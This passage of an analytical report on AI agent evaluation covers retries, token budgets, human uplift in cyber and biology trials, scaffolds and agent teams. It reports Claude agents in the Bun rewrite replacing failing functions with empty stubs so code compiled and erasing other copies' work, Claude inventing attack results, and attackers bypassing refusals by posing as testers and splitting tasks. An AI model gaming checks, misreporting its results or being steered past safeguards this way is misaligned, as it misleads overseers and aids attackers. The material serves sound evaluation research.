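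In the main experiment, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run and use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When its context grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary. If the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, the software ended the run.

Each model ran every task five times under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the agent learned only that the software had saved its answer. With oracle feedback, it received a reliable signal of whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The middle columns of the table show the rise in success rate, in percentage points, from the first submission to the best of any number of submissions. The last column compares one run with ten shorter runs that share the same total token budget.

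| Benchmark | Token limit per run | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | One long run → ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% → 78.4% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% → 65.3% |

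Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, so a test that accepts only one answer would have underestimated these models. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain from resubmitting. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, and on that benchmark the models kept finding new correct answers for about a dozen submissions. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. Feedback also raised the success rate significantly on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the difference could have been due to chance.

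The gains without feedback still depend on someone other than the agent recognising a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. In a small pilot, another language model could often pick out the best answer, which would let a user get some of the gain without already knowing the correct one.

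Most failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench ended because the agent was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. So later attempts within a single run can depend almost completely on earlier ones. Starting a new run removes the earlier answers from the agent's context and can lead it to try a different approach.

### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues (section 3.3.2) tested fresh starts by dividing a fixed token budget among one, two, five or ten runs. At the largest budgets, ten short runs beat one long run on average on all five benchmarks. The gain was 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but only 3 to 6 on the benchmarks where the agent had to run code and use tools.

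The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam shows that starting afresh is useful once an agent is stuck. It doesn't show that short runs use tokens more efficiently. A long run that stopped because the agent was repeating itself left the rest of its token budget unused, while the ten short runs could use more of theirs.

The HealthBench gain deserves less weight for a different reason. The language model that graded the answers often gave very different grades from two stronger models. It graded too high about as often as too low, so McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out. They do in an average, but taking the best of ten attempts favours answers that were graded too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gain there.

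Short runs help only if each one is long enough to make progress. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also gained less from repeated short runs, probably because they make better use of a long one. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although that part of the study had only twelve problems.

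A complete project can therefore need a long run where a component test does not, so a token budget that is ample for each component can be far too small for the whole. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model could finish the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who divided 100 million tokens among ten runs would presumably have recorded ten failures, even for a model that could finish the attack in one run with the full amount. AISI also compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on different tasks, and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and week-long work would take billions.

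The two cyber benchmarks also show how a low token limit hides ability. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of human work to 14. But HealthBench scores hardly rose beyond the usual 16,000 tokens, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

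On some long projects, models make more progress with much larger token budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### What an attempt costs

Another attempt at a task done entirely on a computer can be very cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the tests, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a $10 run succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the average would be $10,000, which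 many criminal groups could afford.

A longer run isn't always the best use of money. AISI and Irregular found that as they raised the token budget for each run, the cost per success first fell, because short runs rarely finished, and then rose. Past some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is following a hopeless approach. An operator who knows roughly where that point lies can stop such runs and start new ones.

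Physical work is harder to repeat than writing. An agent can rewrite the instructions for a laboratory procedure a hundred times in an afternoon, but the person in the laboratory needs materials, equipment and perhaps several weeks for each trial. Repetition still matters over a long project. If each trial takes three weeks and has an independent 5% chance of success, a group can run 17 trials in a year, with a 58% chance that at least one works. An evaluator would greatly underestimate a patient group's chance of success by counting only the first trial, and would overestimate the chance for a group with limited materials by assuming hundreds of trials.

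Some actions can't be repeated because they change the situation. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't try again to read it. Huang and colleagues saw less drastic losses in a simulated robot task. An agent powered by a DeepSeek model lifted a block, lost it while trying to carry it, and spent many more turns getting it back before it could start stacking. Because its next attempt didn't start from the point it had reached, treating all the attempts as independent tries at the final step would have overestimated the agent.

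A defender who notices a failed attack can make the next one harder or prevent it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even an attacker with unlimited money would eventually succeed only about 34% of the time. AISI's simulated attacks had no active defenders, so repeated runs in them can exaggerate an agent's prospects against a well-guarded target. The limit is weaker for a criminal who will accept any victim, because an alarm at one company need not stop an attempt on the next.

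### Recognising success

The gains measured by pass@*k* disappear if nobody can identify the successful attempt. An operator who picks at random from ten candidate solutions, one of them correct, has a 10% chance of choosing the right one. Success is easy to check for some steps, such as finding a password that opens an account. It is much harder to tell whether a plan will work or whether an untested procedure is right, and the people who most need an agent's help may be the least able to judge its answers.

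Taking the most common answer is one way to choose among attempts without a way to check them, but it fails when the attempts share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because if each question has four options, 15 people guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

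An unreliable check is a bigger problem on harder tasks. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, and a check accepts every success and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept 50 successes and about 48 failures, so an accepted result has only a 51% chance of being right. More attempts produce more accepted results but do not raise that percentage.

Agents sometimes stop retrying because they wrongly believe that they have succeeded. In one of the sitting tasks that Huang and colleagues set, two agents walked up to a couch, issued the command to sit, said they were seated and stopped. The simulator recorded that neither had met the conditions for sitting. Both still had some or most of their permitted turns left, but without a reliable signal of whether they had succeeded, they had no reason to use them. Errors that stop a program from running are easier to notice. In a series of robot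 tasks, feedback helped agents get their code running again in 62 of 65 episodes with such errors, but it didn't help them fix their plans, and they completed the whole sequence in only three of those 62.

An evaluator can separate these effects by running the same component test with one submission, with several submissions and no feedback, and with the feedback a real user would have. Oracle feedback is realistic when an exploit gives immediate access to a server, but it would lead the evaluator to overestimate the agent on a laboratory step whose result appears weeks later.

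### People also try again

People and organizations, like AI agents, can often try a task more than once. Ariane 5 flew again after its first launch failed. The volunteers who learned to drive McDermott's robot often needed several runs to reach the required standard. A criminal group can send out many fraudulent messages, and a laboratory can repeat a failed experiment. Software agents differ mainly in how cheaply and quickly they can repeat a task, and in how many copies can work at once.

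People also learn between attempts, so their chance of success may rise with each one. A fresh copy of an agent has no memory of earlier failures unless the scaffold gives it notes about them. Those notes may keep it from repeating a mistake, but they may also lead it back to the same mistaken approach. Evaluators comparing an agent with a person should therefore give both the same opportunity to retry and learn, or compare what each can achieve for the same money. Comparing an agent's best result from ten runs with a person's first attempt would exaggerate the agent's advantage.

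## Human users who join the parts

An operator who only restarts a failed agent gives it very little help. A user who badly wants the project to succeed can also carry out a step the agent always fails, tell it something it doesn't know, or discard a bad result before it spoils the next step. But users can also make mistakes, so an evaluator who counts only their help will overestimate what the user and agent can do together.

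### An agent alone and an agent with a user

Safety assessments cover two kinds of threat that can look identical in component tests. In an autonomous threat, the agent pursues the whole task itself, possibly against the wishes of the people who run it. Self-replication is the usual example. In an assisted threat, a person with a harmful aim uses the model to achieve it.

If an agent can never do the seventh step of the earlier ten-step task but has an independent 90% chance of completing each of the others, it can't complete the task alone. If a user reliably does the seventh step, the chance of completing the task is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 0.39. This is slightly better than the 0.35 for an agent with a 90% chance at all ten steps, because the user never fails at the seventh.

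An agent's failure at one step is good reason for reassurance about an autonomous threat, provided the agent can't avoid the step or get somebody else to do it through payment or deception. In an assisted threat, the failure is reassuring only if the likely users can't do the step either. A model that can't handle laboratory equipment may still be very useful to a trained virologist who needs help with programming.

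An agent acting alone must do every part of a task itself, so each component it passes brings it closer to doing the whole task. But a user gains little from a model that can do only what the user can already do or look up. Evaluators of assisted threats therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would have anyway, usually the internet.

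### What the user has to be able to do

Everything a user can contribute takes some skill.

| What the user adds | What the user needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Knowledge of how such projects usually go | The user spends weeks on a step the project doesn't need |
| Missing knowledge | The right information, and a sense of what the agent lacks | The user omits something important or passes on a false belief |
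| Physical work | Practised hands, equipment and materials | The user follows correct instructions but spoils the sample |
| Judgement of quality | The ability to tell a good result from a plausible one | The user accepts a wrong answer and builds on it |
| A restart after failure | An idea of where the trouble began | The user restarts from a point that was already spoiled |

A user who carries out the agent's advice by hand can also lower the chance of success on steps that the agent does well. Suppose the user still supplies the seventh step reliably but must carry out the agent's advice on the other nine, and does so correctly 90% of the time. If the advice itself is right 90% of the time, each of those steps succeeds 81% of the time, and the whole task only 15% of the time. If the user carries out the advice correctly only half the time, the chance of completing the whole task falls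 to about 1 in 1,300.

A person and a model can still do better together than either could alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Consultants randomly assigned to have ChatGPT and some training in using it scored higher on three tasks than those without, but not as high as expert data scientists. An evaluator who had tested only ChatGPT on these tasks would have recorded failures and missed its value to a non-specialist. However, the consultants were experienced professionals, unlike many people who might misuse a model.

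### Telling the agent more

A user who knows the target can save an agent a lot of searching. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such knowledge helps, although no human users took part. Its benchmark, RangeBench, consists of 1,148 simulated company networks. In each one, the agent has to break into three machines in a row, reaching the second and third only through the one before. The researchers ran four models on every network with each of three briefings. The table shows how often each model broke into all three machines.

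| What the agent knew at the start | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entry address and the goal | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a map of the network | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| All of that, plus the services to attack, their known flaws and the necessary credentials | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

The map alone made little difference. The final briefing roughly tripled every model's success rate, even though the agents still had to work out the attacks themselves. An evaluator who used only the shortest briefing would greatly underestimate what Kimi-K3 could do for a dishonest employee who already knew the network. A component test that names the server and its flaw overestimates what an agent can do when it has to find them itself.

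Saving the agent a search may not explain all of the gain. Jiang and colleagues point out that the longest briefing names publicly known flaws, which the models may have read about in training. The briefings were also always correct, whereas a real user might be wrong about which software a server runs. The later steps remained difficult even with good information. With the longest briefing, Kimi-K3 broke into the first machine in 73.8% of runs, but in about a quarter of those it never reached the end.

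### Skilled attackers and a few decisions

Skilled users may not need to spend much time helping the AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company discovered in September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

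People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. After that, according to Anthropic's full report, they mostly reviewed and approved its work. They decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic outlines, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

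The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the effort and doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims carefully. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A few minutes of checking by someone who knew what to look for may have determined whether hours of the model's work were useful.

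The attackers also bypassed Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by claiming to be testing a client's defences and dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. A test of whether a model refuses a complete attack can therefore give false reassurance if the user can divide the work and hide its purpose.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which could see only the group's use of Claude and inferred the division of labour partly from the pace and volume of requests. There is no estimate of what the same people would have achieved without a model. Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale, but this case can't show that, because Anthropic describes the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

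### Novices at a desk

Novices gain a lot from using models on written work, but they don't get everything the models can offer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions and computer tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

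On most of the tests, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This result deserves little weight because some participants found the exam's questions online.

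Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When those with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Most of them tried to verify what the models told them, but checking doesn't help much if you can't recognise an error.

An evaluator who used a model's own score to predict what a novice could do with it would have overestimated the risk on most of these tests. But the gap might be easy to close. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who simply copied the model's answer would have matched its score, though copying is harder when the answer is a laboratory procedure.

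### Novices at a laboratory bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether such a model would help a novice do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks, 77 of them could use leading models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

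The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent marker. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so the participants had to find a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

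Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence about whether models help. The success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without, and two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, which ran the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could easily swing the result.

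Participants succeeded more often on the individual tasks. In the cell task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on average. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the group with models had a higher completion rate. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that a person with models was 1.42 times as likely as a person without them to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

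Multiplying the uplift on each part can overstate the uplift on the whole. The researchers' statistical model estimated that AI models raise the chance of completing all three tasks by a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task factor of 1.42 would give 2.86. One reason to expect a smaller figure is that the same capable people may succeed at several tasks. If everyone who manages the hardest task also manages the other two, then help on the easier ones adds nothing to the number who complete all three.

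The trial was itself closer to a set of component tests than to an end-to-end test. Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task, so they didn't depend on what they had assembled earlier, and they didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory. A real project would be harder in these respects, so even a 5% success rate is too high an estimate for a novice starting from nothing. But a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks, ask an expert, or use a better model.

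### Poor hands or poor advice

A lack of manual skill at the bench seemed to explain the low success rates. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and watching someone handle cells may well teach more than reading about it. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

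In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implies. The rate may be lower, because some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

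Choosing the pieces only requires analysing information, so a model can do it without any physical work. The models often chose wrongly, and the novices didn't catch the mistake. A specialist might have caught it, so the same advice could have been useful to a specialist but ruinous to a novice.

Each improvement in the models helps if the barrier is bad advice, but better advice may change little if the barrier is manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions. This suggests that the trial's results are out of date for current models, although better advice doesn't show how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

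### Good engineering without good judgement

Even an agent that needs no help with the technical parts may need a person to judge the result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

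The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Yet both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. If an evaluator had tested the engineering skills separately, the agents would have passed many of the tests.

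The agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent could ask a copy of the model to review its drafts, and these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews listed many of the faults that the human experts later considered fatal, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to rethink the research.

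A good supervisor could have read the same reviews, picked out the fatal objection and told the agent to start over. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A novice supervisor would probably have been no better than the agent at telling which objections mattered.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which could have prejudiced them against other approaches. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, failed in much the same ways. But original research for a leading conference is a demanding standard. Many harmful projects need nothing original, and poor judgement matters less in projects where success is easy to check.

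### Whether a user raises or lowers the estimate

These results support two opposite readings of a component test. The RangeBench results and the espionage campaign support the view that a model that passes nine parts out of ten is nearly as dangerous as one that passes them all, because somebody will supply the missing part. The two biology studies support the view that component scores exaggerate the danger, at least for novices and the models of 2025, because people ask the wrong questions, believe wrong answers and botch the physical work.

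The two readings mostly concern different users, so they conflict less than they seem to. The alarming reading fits a skilled person who lacks time, or who lacks one particular skill that the model has. Even then it can overstate the risk, since someone expert enough to fill every gap in a model's abilities might have managed without it. The reassuring reading fits a novice who depends on the model for nearly everything and can't check any of it. The novice's inability to catch mistakes is a fragile protection, because novices learn, they can hire people, and better models may make fewer mistakes for them to miss. A developer who relies on user error to argue that a model is safe needs to test the argument again with each new model.

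An evaluator can make the assumption about the user explicit by asking, for each component the agent fails, whether a particular kind of user could do the step, or buy or find the result. If so, the evaluator gives the agent that result and tests the rest of the task, as Jiang's team did with its briefings. Some of these results should contain mistakes that such a user might plausibly make. Where the user has to carry out or judge the work, only a trial with real people will show how much is lost.

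The user's judgement can matter as much as the missing skill. In the ten-step example, the chance of completing the task is 19% if the user gets the seventh step right only half the time and can't tell when it is wrong. If the user is no better at the step but can recognise a bad result, and has the time and materials to try again, the chance can rise to almost 39%.

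## Scaffolds and teams of agents that join the parts

Software can join the parts of an agent's work when no user is there to do it. The scaffolds in most component tests only run the model's commands and return the results. A more elaborate scaffold can split a project into parts, start a separate copy of the model for each one, and combine what the copies produce. An evaluator who assumes that a single agent has to keep the whole project in order will underestimate a model with such a scaffold. But on some tasks, a team of agents does much worse than one agent working alone.

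### What the scaffold does

The details vary, but a scaffold of this kind goes through roughly these steps:

1. Plan: it sends the goal to the model, which returns a list of parts, their order and what each should deliver.
2. Assign: it starts a fresh copy of the model for each part, with only the instructions and files that the part needs.
3. Store: it saves each result where later copies can read it.
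4. Test: it checks the result by running a program, or by having another copy look for faults.
5. Return failures: it sends any error message to a copy of the model, which tries to fix the fault, and then repeats the test.

The last two steps can make a large difference. In the earlier ten-step example, if tests caught 80% of the failed steps and the agent had one independent second try at each of those, the chance of completing the task would rise from 35% to 75%.

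Each copy also works in conditions much like those of a component test, with an almost empty context and one clear job. The models in Everitt's study took too few measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. A scaffold could assign the measuring to a copy that has nothing else to do. Component scores may therefore predict performance on the parts more accurately for an agent with this kind of scaffold than for one that does everything in a single run.

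The engineering record gives less reason for pessimism about systems of agents than about rockets. Ariane 5's main computer couldn't recognise that a diagnostic message wasn't flight data. A model that gets an error message where it expected a number can read the message, work out which neighbouring part failed, and adjust its own output, so two parts that don't fit at first can end up working together without being redesigned. This advantage disappears when the mismatch leaves no visible sign, since a plausible number in the wrong unit could mislead a model as easily as a conventional program.

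Ordinary language is also less precise than an engineer's interface specification. One copy may write that a server "is done", meaning that it has finished exploring the server, and the next may think that the first has already copied the files. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that when one agent's output becomes another's input, an unchecked error can pass down the whole chain. If one handoff in fifty garbles something essential, all nine handoffs in a ten-step task succeed 83% of the time, and the 75% above falls to 63%.

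### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a scaffold joined the parts of an unusually large project. Bun is a program that runs and tests software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the translation took 11 days in May 2026 and about 50 automated workflows.

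Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other copies. After a trial on three files, the scaffold worked through all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

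When they finished, none of the code worked, although two reviewers had checked every line. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, eventually reported about 16,000 errors. The scaffold sorted these and assigned them as new jobs, then did the same with crashes and failed tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The tests later passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

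Multiplying component scores would have been useless here. If each file had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 1,448 would be right with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>66</sup>. But files could be wrong at first, because the compiler and the tests kept finding mistakes and the scaffold kept sending them back to be fixed.

About two minutes into the main run, some copies also issued commands that hid or erased other copies' unsaved work. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't do its job. A model that can adapt to an error message can therefore either fix the fault or get around the test. Each time, Sumner noticed the problem and changed the instructions in the loop. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and making such changes. He had written the original program,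 so few people could have supervised the work as well.

The project also had an unusually good way to check its success, because Bun's existing tests contained about a million separate checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could be run on both the old and new versions, which Willison (2026) calls a crucial enabling factor. Laboratory procedures don't have automatic checks on this scale.

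One success proves that a scaffold, a model and a skilled supervisor can do this, but we can't tell from it how often they would succeed, since an abandoned attempt would probably not have been published. Sumner didn't try the same job with one agent or without the reviewers, so nobody knows how much each part of the scaffold contributed. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His claim that Anthropic's Claude Code now runs on the new version has some outside support, because Willison found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the latest official release was still 1.3.14.

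### A plan by itself

An experiment with phone apps isolated the plan, one of the things a scaffold can provide. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) set agents 100 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or adding a contact, across 52 Android apps. When only the app changed, the success rate across eleven agents fell from 38.7% on apps from an established benchmark to 27.3% on other apps that did the same job.

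To test whether a plan would help, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of subgoals for each task from the instruction, without access to the app. Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list, from the same starting point and with the same automatic check of the result. With the list, success rose from 37.8% to 40.9% in five categories, including text messages, maps and clocks, but fell from 18.3% to 14.8% in the other five, including calendars, notes and finance. One agent gained 9.6 points in the first group, while the other four agents' gains there were small enough to be due to chance.

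Tran and colleagues suggest that the list covered what to do but not where to find the right button in an unfamiliar app. They note that if an agent succeeds only with the list, this particular list changed the outcome, but another might not have. If the agent fails both with and without it, the result shows little, because the list may have been incomplete or wrong. An evaluator who concludes that an agent can't do the steps because it failed with a plan would be overlooking that possibility.

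The lists were also fixed in advance. No software tested the result of each subgoal, reported errors to the agent or revised the plan based on what the app showed. The experiment therefore shows that a generic plan can add little, but it doesn't show how much a scaffold like Sumner's would have helped the same agents.

### One agent or a team

A scaffold that starts several agents has to divide its budget among them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dividing it improves results by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software combines their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task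 with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than a single agent. The table's last column shows the change in success rate relative to the single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
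|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical jobs from a command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

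The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%. An evaluator who relied on that average would badly underestimate a team on the financial work, where a coordinator raised the success rate to 63.1%, and overestimate a team on PlanCraft, where independent agents reached only 17%.

The financial questions split naturally into separate parts. One agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the list of available materials to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the materials. The team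 used up its budget on messages.

Human training shows almost the opposite pattern, since practising parts separately hurt people, on average, only when the parts had to be done at the same time. A person who has practised every step brings all of that knowledge to the full task, whereas a team splits it among several agents, each of which has only its own part and what the others report. This split matters most when every step depends on the one before it.

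Teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The large gain came on work where single agents did poorly, so testing one agent would have suggested a weakness there. But a low single-agent score isn't enough to predict a large gain, because single agents also did poorly on Terminal-Bench, where teams did hardly any better.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but someone planning an attack could use a larger budget. A team that loses because its messages use up its rounds might do better with five times as many rounds, which Kim and colleagues did not test. The models also date from 2025, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

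Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones, but these figures estimate how much extra work failed coordination caused. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of single agents. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

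### When each agent knows only part

A component test usually gives the agent every fact it needs, but in a team, one member may need a fact that only another member has. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, tested eight models on legal, financial, medical and software problems. For each problem, they identified a small set of facts that together settled the answer, so that removing any one left it uncertain. They compared three conditions: a single model received all the facts, each member of a team received some of them, or the members received documents and had to find the facts themselves.

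Spreading the facts over a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and making the members find those facts in documents lowered it by another 19.9. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, so the problems were solvable. The second loss may have little to do with teamwork, because a single agent can also miss a fact in a long document. The comparison also makes teams look worse than they would against a realistic lone agent, because a model that receives only the decisive facts has an easier job than almost any agent in a real project.

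Members with nothing useful to contribute could make a team much less successful. On 44 tax problems, some members held none of the decisive facts. When Park and colleagues gave those members background documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. When the researchers then deleted these members' messages and had the model redo only the final decision, the rate rose to 68.9%. The useful facts had been in the conversation, but the extra messages had distracted or misled the model making the decision.

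In these teams, failing to combine correct information seems to have lowered success more than the spread of false information between members did. In records of other conversations, removing only the later remarks that built on an earlier mistake raised success by 1 to 8 points, though for one of the two models tested the gain could have been due to chance. Adding sentences that correctly combined the facts, without stating the answer, raised success by 6 to 18 points.

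Operators can reduce some of these losses. Raising the maximum length of a message from 32 to 128 tokens lifted GPT-5.5's success on two sets of legal problems from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. Coordinators sometimes asked a member such a narrow question that it reported only some of its facts, and broader requests helped. Park and colleagues also trained a small model to work in teams by rewarding good final decisions. Its score on new financial problems rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, but the improvement in a second experiment, on legal problems, barely carried over to a new set of contracts.

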